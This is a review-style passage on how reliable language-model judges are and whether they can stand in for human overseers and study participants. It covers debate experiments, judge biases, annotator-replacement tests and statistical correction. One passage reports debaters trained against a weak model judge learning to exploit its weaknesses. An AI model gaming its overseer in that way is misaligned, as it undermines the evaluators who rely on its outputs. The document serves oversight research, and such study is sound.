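*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that a model judge gave low marks to interpretations that went beyond a speaker's literal words, even when people thought the inference was right. The judge also gave top marks to some interpretations that stayed close to the original topic but that people found thin. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A study that relied on such a judge could reject an honest explanation because it expresses doubt, but comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings would reveal the bias.

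There is no well-supported example of a bias that only people have. Bias in response to gender and ethnicity labels may be one, because these labels hardly changed the models' judgments, but the cue experiments did not test people. If people do react to the labels, models would judge more fairly than people but would be less suitable as substitutes for them in studies.

People and models both prefer text labelled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages chose the AI-written one 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. The 13 models in the same experiment also favoured the passage labelled as human-written.

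Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor models reliably noticed false content in explanations. Both people's and models' ratings correlated with the length of the explanation. This is weaker evidence of a length bias than the padding experiment provides, because the explanations also differed in content.

The evidence that plausible wording biases people is less direct. Cai and colleagues had four people rate a sample of the study's explanations. The plausible ones scored 4.54 out of 5 for coherence and the controls 1.92, but the raters did not say whether the explanations made them accept an answer. In Hong and Roth's first study, volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations but hardly more accurate. People probably have this bias too, but its size relative to the models' is unknown.

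A bias that model judges share with people is the hardest to notice because it makes their ratings agree. If both rate a false explanation 4.5 out of 5, comparing their ratings won't reveal the error. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with human ratings supports a judge only if the human ratings are valid. Researchers therefore need cases where they know whether an explanation is true without relying on human or model ratings.

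*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses exact rule systems, so a program can calculate whether changing the facts that an explanation mentions could reverse the decision. In one case, a family applies for public housing but has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. A model explains that the application failed because of the assets. This is true, but if the family reapplies with assets under the limit, it will fail because of the home.

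Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would leave the applicant denied even after acting on them. Model judges passed nearly every explanation when asked only whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. People might well make the same mistake as the judges that checked only correctness, since the explanation about assets is clear and true. In that case, human ratings would not have revealed the problem.

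### Remedies

Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for one position. But if a judge always picks the second response, every pair averages to a tie, and the results don't show which response is better.

Blinding a model judge means removing names, dates and other labels so that they can't affect its verdict. The judge still sees the writing style, which may let it recognise its own work. Blinding can't remove length or plausible wording either, because they are part of the explanation, but researchers can set the same length limit for every method.

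**Panels of different models.** A panel helps when its members have different biases. Preferences for opposite positions may partly cancel out, but averaging won't correct the scores if all the judges become more lenient. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the average over 14 judges from five model families still fell by 12.7 points. Models from different companies don't necessarily have different biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

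**Changing the prompt** Cai and colleagues told ten model judges to be conservative about accepting answers, which increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average. Telling the judges to work out their own answer first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered another small model's by 1 point, so the effect needs to be tested on each judge.

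Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quoted evidence on each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes alone. This cut the effect of padding to at most 2% of verdicts. Only listing the criteria in the prompt made the effect larger than the ordinary prompt did, at 9% to 14% of verdicts. The judges that took notes also declared more ties, which was correct for the paraphrased summaries in most of these tests but could hide small real differences between explanations. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

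Researchers can test a judge by adding explanations they know to be false to the set it rates and counting how many of them it passes. The false explanations have to be plausible, because a judge that easily rejects reasoning taken from a different question may still accept a convincing error.

The results can also correct a pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of explanations known to be sound and 60% of the planted false ones. If it passes 78% of the explanations from a new method, and s is the share that are really sound, then

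0.90 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s) = 0.78,

so s is 60%. This assumes that the method's own false explanations are as hard to spot as the planted ones. Giving the same planted explanations to human raters would show whether people miss them too.

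## Model judges in place of human overseers

In oversight experiments, researchers often use a weaker language model to judge a stronger one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called their model judges stand-ins for human judges and used them to save money and time. Their experiments on nine sets of questions took about 5 million model calls, more than any group of volunteers could match. Model judges also let researchers control the gap in ability between judge and debaters by keeping the same debaters and changing the judge.

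The results predict how people would do only if a weak model is weak in the same way as a person. A small model may fail because it reasons badly, even though it has read something about almost every subject, while a person who reasons well may fail because they know nothing about the subject. People and models must also be about equally likely to know the answer beforehand, and the same arguments must change their answers.

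### The first comparisons with people

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both people and models judge debates over questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. The model judge and the debaters were all GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge was weaker only because it lacked the story. The researchers trained and selected the 21 human judges from a pool of 30 recruits.

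| Accuracy | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The model judge ranked the three conditions in the same order as human judges did, and debate raised its accuracy by 28 percentage points, the same gain as for humans. But consultancy helped the model much less than it helped people, so its results overstated debate's advantage over consultancy (22 points instead of 10).

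Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge, for example on maths and logic questions. Debate beat consultancy again, but whether it beat having the judge answer directly depended on the judge. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. We can't predict from these results how debate would affect human judges, because we don't know which of the four models people resemble.

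Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation. They also suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models fine-tuned mainly to answer questions. People have listened to others argue all their lives, so they could judge better than a model's poor result suggests.

### More accurate, but not more human

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy after debate was 70.1% for people, 69.8% for default model judges and 78.5% for model judges with personas that matched the participants' demographics and beliefs. The 78.5% comes from debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it. The debaters knew nothing about the human judges, so the fairer comparison is 77.3%, the persona judges' accuracy when the debaters didn't know the persona.

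Rahman and colleagues also had model judges repeat each human session, and counted how often the model's verdict matched the person's:

| Agreement with people | Default judge | Persona judge |
|---|---|---|
| After consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| After debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

They compared these rates with 50%. Given the two accuracies, however, chance agreement between people and the default judges is

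0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 58%.

For the persona judges, the agreement expected from accuracy alone is 61%. The default judges therefore agreed with people about 10 points more often than unrelated judges of the same accuracy would have, and the persona judges only about 5 points more often (a kappa calculated on errors of roughly 0.24 and 0.13, respectively). Each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so the difference between the two kinds of judge could be chance. The personas made verdicts after debate more accurate, but there is no sign that they made them more like people's. Personas did help after consultancy, where the default judge had agreed with people about half the time.

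The higher accuracy is a reason to use persona judges as overseers, at least for claims like these. It is weak evidence about supervising more capable systems, because GPT-4o was both the debater and the judge. The judge may also have known some of the answers already, since so much has been written about COVID-19.

The persona judges' higher accuracy is a drawback when they stand in for people. People were wrong after 29.9% of debates and the persona judges after 22.7%, so the judges could have reproduced at most about three quarters of the human errors.

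A good stand-in would also have to reproduce the differences in who benefits from debate. People with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points and not significant. We can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether personas show the same pattern.

### People who gained from debate, and models that mostly didn't

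*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to model judges. It reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded some exploratory research and gave up. Finally, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the specific statements again.

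The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. In two other experiments, people also judged the same claim before and after a debate, before discussing it with others. Their gains from the debate were 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither was significant. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16, so the benefit itself is well supported.

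The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, a barely significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). The other three commercial models changed little, and all three small open models became less accurate.

### How much of the contrast comes from the starting point

A judge that is already right 85% of the time has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If a is the starting accuracy, l the share of right answers that the judge gives up and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

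accuracy after debate = a × (1 − l) + (1 − a) × g.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out l and g for people and for the commercial models without assigned beliefs. The last column applies them to a judge that starts out right half the time:

| Judge | Before | After | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | After, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% | 59% |
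| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 6% | 30% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% | 54% |

On these figures, every model in the table would have gained from debate if it had known as little as people did. If people had instead started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have ended at about 77%, a larger fall than Claude Sonnet 4's.

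These projections are rough because the correction rates are based on only 14 to 30 initial wrong answers per model. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy also makes its errors mostly on the hardest claims, and might correct a larger share of them if they included easier claims. Still, the different starting points could account for most of the contrast in the paper's title.

The models still aren't good stand-ins for human judges. GPT-5.2 gave up 1% of its right answers, while people gave up 16%. An experimenter using GPT-5.2 in place of people would conclude that debate almost never leads judges to abandon right answers.

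The small open models instead tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma 3 4B dropped from 67.7% to 27.3%. This position bias largely explains their losses after debate, so those losses are weak evidence of how people weigh arguments.

### Assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues anticipated the problem of high starting accuracy. In other versions of the experiment, they gave each model judge a true or false general belief in its prompt, so that about half its answers would be wrong at the start. These are the accuracies before and after debate:

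| Judge | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 64.6% → 70.2% | 28.0% → 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate moved people with false beliefs 16 points towards the truth. Of the five models, it moved two further from the truth, had little effect on one, and partly corrected the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much as people did but still ended far below them.

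The models also followed their assigned beliefs more rigidly than people followed their own. People's specific answers fitted their general belief about 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models. A person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist may still have heard of a ban on them, but a model prompted with that belief usually gives the answer it implies. Personas similarly exaggerate the differences between groups in surveys.

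Assigning a model a false belief also doesn't remove its knowledge of the facts. Without an assigned belief, the commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, so they must already have had most of the facts. A debate can give a person new information, but it may only affect whether a model with an assigned false belief stays in character. The prompt made that choice harder by instructing the judge both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handled these competing instructions.

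GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its errors when it was assigned no belief, but when it was assigned a false one, it gave up most of the few right answers it had. One paragraph of the prompt can therefore make the same model look like a very good or a very bad judge of the same debates.

In the human experiments, more confident verdicts were more often right. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the experiments with panels of model judges, confidence mostly tracked the assigned belief, and judges with false beliefs were less confident when they were right. A lab planning to send only low-confidence verdicts for review could draw the wrong conclusion from such judges.

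Carro and colleagues also altered the internal activity of the three small open models to keep it close to the pattern for a chosen character, such as someone with little scientific training and a fear of flying. This alone barely instilled the false beliefs in two of the models. Combining it with prompts worked better, but debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any version.

### How both studies can be right

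Rahman and colleagues present persona judges as promising supervisors, while Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that the benefits of debate extend to AI supervisors. Rahman and colleagues based their conclusion on how accurate people and models were after debate, whereas Carro and colleagues focused on how much debate changed their accuracy. The studies agree on the first measure, because every commercial model without an assigned belief also ended up more accurate than people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Both studies also found that people were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 10 points in one and 9 in the other.

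The two studies assigned different kinds of beliefs. The COVID-19 personas held views on the origin of the virus, vaccines and masks, but these seldom implied an answer about the specific claim. A judge who believes that masks work could still accept or reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The model could therefore keep its persona and still use what it knew. The other study used false general beliefs written to lead to the wrong specific answer, so a model that followed its assigned belief would nearly always be wrong.

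The studies also differed in what the debaters could tell the judge. Those in the COVID-19 study were given reference sources to cite, so they could offer new evidence. Those in the 2026 study had only their own knowledge, much of which the commercial judges shared. The story experiment by Khan and colleagues is the extreme case, because the judge couldn't know the answer without the debaters' quotes, and the model judge gained as much as people did. Model judges therefore seem to be better stand-ins for people when the debaters have information that neither could already know.

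### Overseers who know what the AI thinks

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system would have given if nobody had assigned it a side. A real overseer often would know this, and would probably also know that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this situation.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. People who consulted the model were right on 71% of the questions, compared with 75% for the model alone, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

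Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, a little like a one-round debate. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. That finding is exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance.

Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar with model judges. When an AI system chose which side to argue and nobody opposed it, the judges were inaccurate whenever it chose wrong. They did much better in those cases when a second system argued the other side, but they also doubted more of the right answers. Human judges also improved, without doubting more of the right answers. This is one of the few cases in which an experiment with model judges came close to predicting a human result.

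In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to each one, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and finding support for one of them may have made the whole answer seem more reliable.

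Ten other people answered the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as that of the 106 people who saw them, but two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. With only ten people, this may be luck. It could also mean that seeing the AI's answer lowers the best researchers' accuracy, an effect that a stand-in would not show if it reproduced only the average.

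Researchers could give a model judge the same answers and search tools, but they would need to compare its result with that of human judges. A model that looks up every claim in a wrong answer might find the error that people overlooked.

### When judges check the critic

A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), helps explain why debate benefits some model judges and not others. In its experiments, which had no human participants, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic of the same kind stated whether it agreed. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the first model nor the critic had to defend a position it judged false.

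Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. In those three, it raised the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two.

The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked far less once a critic took part. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

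The second condition is the uncertain one for people. A programmer can run the input that a critic claims will break the code, but someone who doesn't program may be unable to test the claim and may then side with whoever sounds more competent. A model judge that always runs the test would make the critic look more useful than it would be to a non-programmer.

The critic's first statement gave most of the benefit, and the rebuttals added almost nothing. If that holds for people, a human overseer could read one solution and one critique instead of a three-round debate. That would be cheap to test, and the shorter texts would also require less patience.

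### The weaknesses a stand-in would need

The simplest human weakness to reproduce in a model judge is not knowing the answer beforehand, because researchers can use private documents or newly written stories that the model has not seen.

Giving in to a single persuasive adviser is harder to match. Rahman and colleagues recorded 140 consultancy sessions in which a person began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. People kept the right answer in only 49% of them. Carro and colleagues ran consultancy with both people and Claude Sonnet 4, and the published figures allow this comparison for the model without an assigned belief:

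| After consultancy | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 44% | 14% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 41% | 23% |
| Change in average confidence (0 to 100) | +16 | −4 |

People changed their minds often, in both directions, and became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers less and became slightly less confident. A lab that used the model instead of people to test whether talking to an AI adviser causes overconfidence would miss the problem.

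Panels of model judges also behaved differently from groups of people. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes in groups of three participants, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Voting gave no significant improvement in panels that consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. Copies of one model tend to share their errors. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven when the judges were different models with different personas. Discussion among people left their accuracy unchanged but made them more confident.

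Inattention is the weakness we know least about, because experimenters try to remove it. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn to keep people's attention, and excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The human results therefore describe fairly careful readers of short debates. An employee reviewing the fortieth AI output of the day could be much less careful, and neither these participants nor a model judge would predict that person's errors well.

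Training makes these differences more important. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, who trained models to win debates before a weaker model judge. Accuracy on maths problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Because they learn the weaknesses of that particular judge, some of their tricks may fail on people, and training may never produce arguments that would fool people but not the model.

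## When model responses can replace or supplement human data

Researchers usually justify a stand-in by pointing to earlier studies in which the model and people gave similar results. According to Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, a number of papers report moderate to high correlations of this kind and argue from them that simulated participants could transform behavioural science. Written out in full, the argument for using a model instead of people in a new study has four premises:

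1. The model's responses matched people's in past studies.
2. The new study resembles those studies.
3. The model's errors are the same in all the conditions that the new study compares.
4. The past match concerned the quantity that the new study measures.

If all four premises are true, a human study would add little. But a researcher who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

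### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that model responses have matched human data in some fields. GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. There is less evidence for studies of explanations. Kenny and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.65, but across only five studies, three of which ranked only three conditions.

Resemblance is harder to establish, because nobody knows beforehand which similarities matter. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models label photographs of skin lesions. All the models that could read images were good enough to replace an annotator on questions about colour, but they struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A researcher who had checked only the colour questions would have expected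 the models to do well on shape too.

Lin points out that attitudes to new technology can shift quickly, while a model's training data stay fixed until the developer retrains it. Human data go out of date too, but a 2023 survey about trust in chatbots at least describes people in a known year, whereas a model's answers mix text from many years.

Past studies can't establish that the errors in model responses will be equal across conditions, because a new explanation method didn't exist when researchers ran them. There is also reason to expect unequal errors, since explanation methods differ in length, tone and how much background knowledge they supply. A ranking of two methods is still correct if their errors differ by less than the gap between the methods in human data, but any difference in errors makes the estimated effect size wrong by that amount.

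The last premise fails when researchers validate a model on one quantity and use it to estimate another. A model that matches average opinions may still almost never give minority answers, and one that matches people's ratings of explanations may not predict how well people can use those explanations.

### The case for substitution, and six objections

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for substitution. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge 464 moral scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from a car. Its judgments correlated at 0.95 with the human averages, and checks for leakage found no sign that it had memorised the scenarios.

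A correlation that high still leaves room for errors that would matter in an experiment. The scenarios ranged from very moral to very immoral, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. The error that remains after the best straight-line adjustment is √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the standard deviation of the human averages. If that standard deviation were 2 points on the study's scale from −4 to 4, the typical error would be about 0.6 points. An experiment that changes one detail of a scenario may be looking for an effect smaller than that. (Two versions of one scenario probably share part of their error, so the comparison would be somewhat better than this suggests.)

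Dillion and colleagues also describe cases where GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve competing intuitions, and Dillion and colleagues suggest that models are most useful when an obvious feature of the situation, such as whether someone acted intentionally, drives people's judgments. They also expect models to do better on long, tedious questionnaires, in the early stages of research and for Western English speakers.

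Despite its title, the paper predicts that models will probably never fully replace human participants, and it advises researchers to let model data change their prior beliefs only a little. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. The two papers disagree less about whether to stop recruiting people than their titles suggest.

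Two of the fallacies Lin describes in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* concern what a language model is: equating text prediction with human intelligence, and attributing a mind to the model. A researcher who only wants to predict an average rating can accept both points and still use a model, because a forecast doesn't have to come from something like a person.

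Another fallacy is to treat a match between model and human answers as an explanation. A digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time by different mechanisms, so similar answers don't show that models and people reach them in similar ways. The mechanism matters even to a forecaster who only wants to predict human answers, because the match may fail when conditions change, just as a power cut stops some digital clocks but not mechanical ones. The objection is therefore strongest for new kinds of study, where the researcher has no past match to rely on.

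Lin also objects to assuming that a model represents the average human, and to personas that treat an identity such as "Black woman" as a fixed set of behaviours. The survey evidence supports both objections. Lin recommends adding context to personas, such as a person's work and concerns. The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that more context helps, though it didn't remove any of the distortions they measured.

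The sixth fallacy Lin describes is substituting model data for human evidence. Lin argues that researchers can't assume a model's results apply to people, so they have to check them against human data, which means they haven't replaced the humans. This is a good argument against collecting no human data at all, but it doesn't rule out collecting human data for a small part of the study and using them to correct the model's results for the rest.

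Dillion and colleagues also hold that a model can act as only one participant. Lin calls this a mistake, because the same model can play a teenager or a pensioner. The evidence on variance collapse partly supports both views, since personas do change a model's answers, but far less than real differences between people change theirs. Lin's later guide, *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, accepts role-play as a way to explore different contexts and gives methods for building personas from more than demographics.

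### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, meaning someone who labels or rates items. It needs no correct answers. Instead, it compares how well the model and each person agree with the remaining people:

1. At least three people and the model annotate the same items. The paper recommends 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and scores, for each item, how closely the model agrees with the remaining people and how closely the left-out person does.
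3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

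The tolerance gives the model credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers, since replacing an expert saves the most. A model can therefore win while doing slightly worse than the person. Suppose that out of 100 items the model is closer to the others on 12, the left-out person is closer on 14, and they tie on 74. The shares are 86% for the model and 88% for the person, so the mean difference is 0.02 in the person's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The test statistic is

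t = (0.02 − ε) / (0.51 / √100).

The model wins with ε = 0.15 (t ≈ −2.5, p = 0.006) but not with ε = 0.1 (t ≈ −1.6, p = 0.06). The same data would count as a win over a graduate student but not over a crowd-worker, so a paper that reports a pass should also report the tolerance ε.

With three annotators, the model has to win against two to pass. Passing shows that, on items like these, the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as one of these three people does, within the tolerance. The significance test accounts for the sampling of items but not of annotators, so three other annotators, or three users of the system instead of three graduate students, could give a different result.

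A pass is also weak evidence that a model can stand in for a sample of people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with fixed answer categories, a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. Such a model's answers would include no minority views, so in the earlier example they would indicate that an explanation misled nobody when it misled 15% of readers.

A model can even pass the test by giving nearly constant answers. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, 89% of the ratings were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B passed the test for consistency because its ratings were similarly lopsided, while most of the stronger models failed. The paper offers an adjustment for uneven answers. It also warns that researchers could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators, and recommends reporting how well the annotators agree.

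In interpretability, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the test to justify their model judge, which won against all three graduate students with a tolerance of 0.15 (p = 0.03). But their task had a known right answer, so accuracy was a more direct measure than agreement among the students, who were sometimes wrong.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to studies in which different people annotate different items. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much disagreement increases. By default, the model passes if the increase is at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt.

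Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a persuasion dataset, where replacing one person with a model lowered the panel's agreement from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. This suggests that models may be poor substitutes for people in studies of how people react to arguments.

Pooling the annotators can also hide a model's failure within a particular group. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test in which a model also fails if it raises the panel's agreement too much. This version suits stand-ins better because unusually consistent answers hide the differences between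 people. No version can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

### Correcting model ratings with a human subsample

These tests end in a yes or no, after which researchers often set the human ratings aside. They can instead keep the human ratings and use them to correct the model's. Suppose a model rates N explanations, and people rate a random sample of n more from the same pool, which the model also rates. With f for a model rating and Y for a human one, the corrected estimate of the human average is

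estimate = (mean of f over the N explanations) + (mean of Y − f over the n explanations).

If the model's ratings average 4.2 out of 5 on the large set, and people rate the sampled explanations an average of 0.7 lower than the model does, the estimated average human rating for the large set is 3.5. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

The correction removes bias no matter how inaccurate the model is. If μ_f is the model's average over the whole pool and μ_Y is the human average, the first part of the estimate has an expected value of μ_f. The second part has an expected value of μ_Y − μ_f, because a random sample represents the pool. These add up to μ_Y.

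A poor model costs precision instead. If the two sets of explanations are independent, their variances add:

variance = σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n,

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and model ratings and ρ is the correlation between them. Take 100 human ratings with a standard deviation of 1 and 2,000 model ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.3:

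- The model's part contributes 0.25/2,000 = 0.000125.
- The differences have a variance of 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which contributes 0.95/100 = 0.0095.
- The total is 0.009625. The variance of an average of m human ratings is 1/m, so the estimate is worth 1/0.009625, or about 104 human ratings.

| Correlation | Variance of the differences | Variance of the estimate | Worth in human ratings |
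|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.012625 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.009625 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.004625 | 216 |

Adding 2,000 model ratings to 100 human ratings can improve the estimate by only as much as four more human ratings would, and if the correlation between model and human ratings is below about 0.26, it makes the estimate worse. Multiplying the model's ratings by a suitable weight prevents this. The best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_f divided by (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation, σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and model ratings, and n and N are the numbers of human and model ratings. With this weight, the estimate is as precise as one from about 109 human ratings at a correlation of 0.3, and 256 at 0.8. With no correlation, the weight is zero and the researcher uses the human average.

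Model and human ratings sometimes correlate weakly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared how two small open models and nine people rated 300 answers to questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The people agreed almost perfectly with one another, but the models' correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. The models also rated the answers 23.0 and 9.5 points too high on average, although they usually gave exactly the same score when asked three times. The correction would remove those biases, but with correlations this low it would save very little human work.

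In the worked example, the model's uncorrected average has a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.1 for the average of 100 human ratings. The model's average therefore looks nine times as precise, but its standard error doesn't account for its bias.

The correction fails if the explanations that humans rate aren't sampled randomly. Suppose the model overrates long explanations by 0.5 points and rates short ones correctly, and half the pool is long. The model's average rating is then 0.25 points too high. If volunteers choose to rate only short explanations, the measured difference between their ratings and the model's is zero, and the correction changes nothing. Researchers may sample some explanations more often than others, but they have to know the sampling probabilities and weight the ratings accordingly.

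Differences between human and model ratings can't be used to correct the model's ratings for a different population, such as nurses when the differences were measured on students, or for a different explanation method. A study that compares methods therefore needs a random human sample for each one. The raters also have to be a fair sample, because 100 ratings from five people contain less information about readers in general than one rating each from 100 people.

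With such a sample, researchers can measure the errors in the new study instead of assuming that past matches carry over or that errors are equal across conditions. They still have to assume that the human ratings measure the right thing. If people and the model both overrate plausible but false explanations, the corrected estimate will still be too high for those explanations.

### How many human ratings to collect

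Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this approach into a plan that researchers can make in advance. The model rates everything, and people rate a random part of it with known probabilities. The researcher first works out how many human ratings the study would need without a model, n*. If the model rates N items, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed:

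n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

Here are the results for a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings:

| Correlation | ρ² | Needed with 2,000 model ratings | Needed with unlimited model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 | 60 |

The last column is n*(1 − ρ²), a minimum that adding more model ratings cannot lower. Using a better model therefore saves much more human work than collecting more ratings from the same model.

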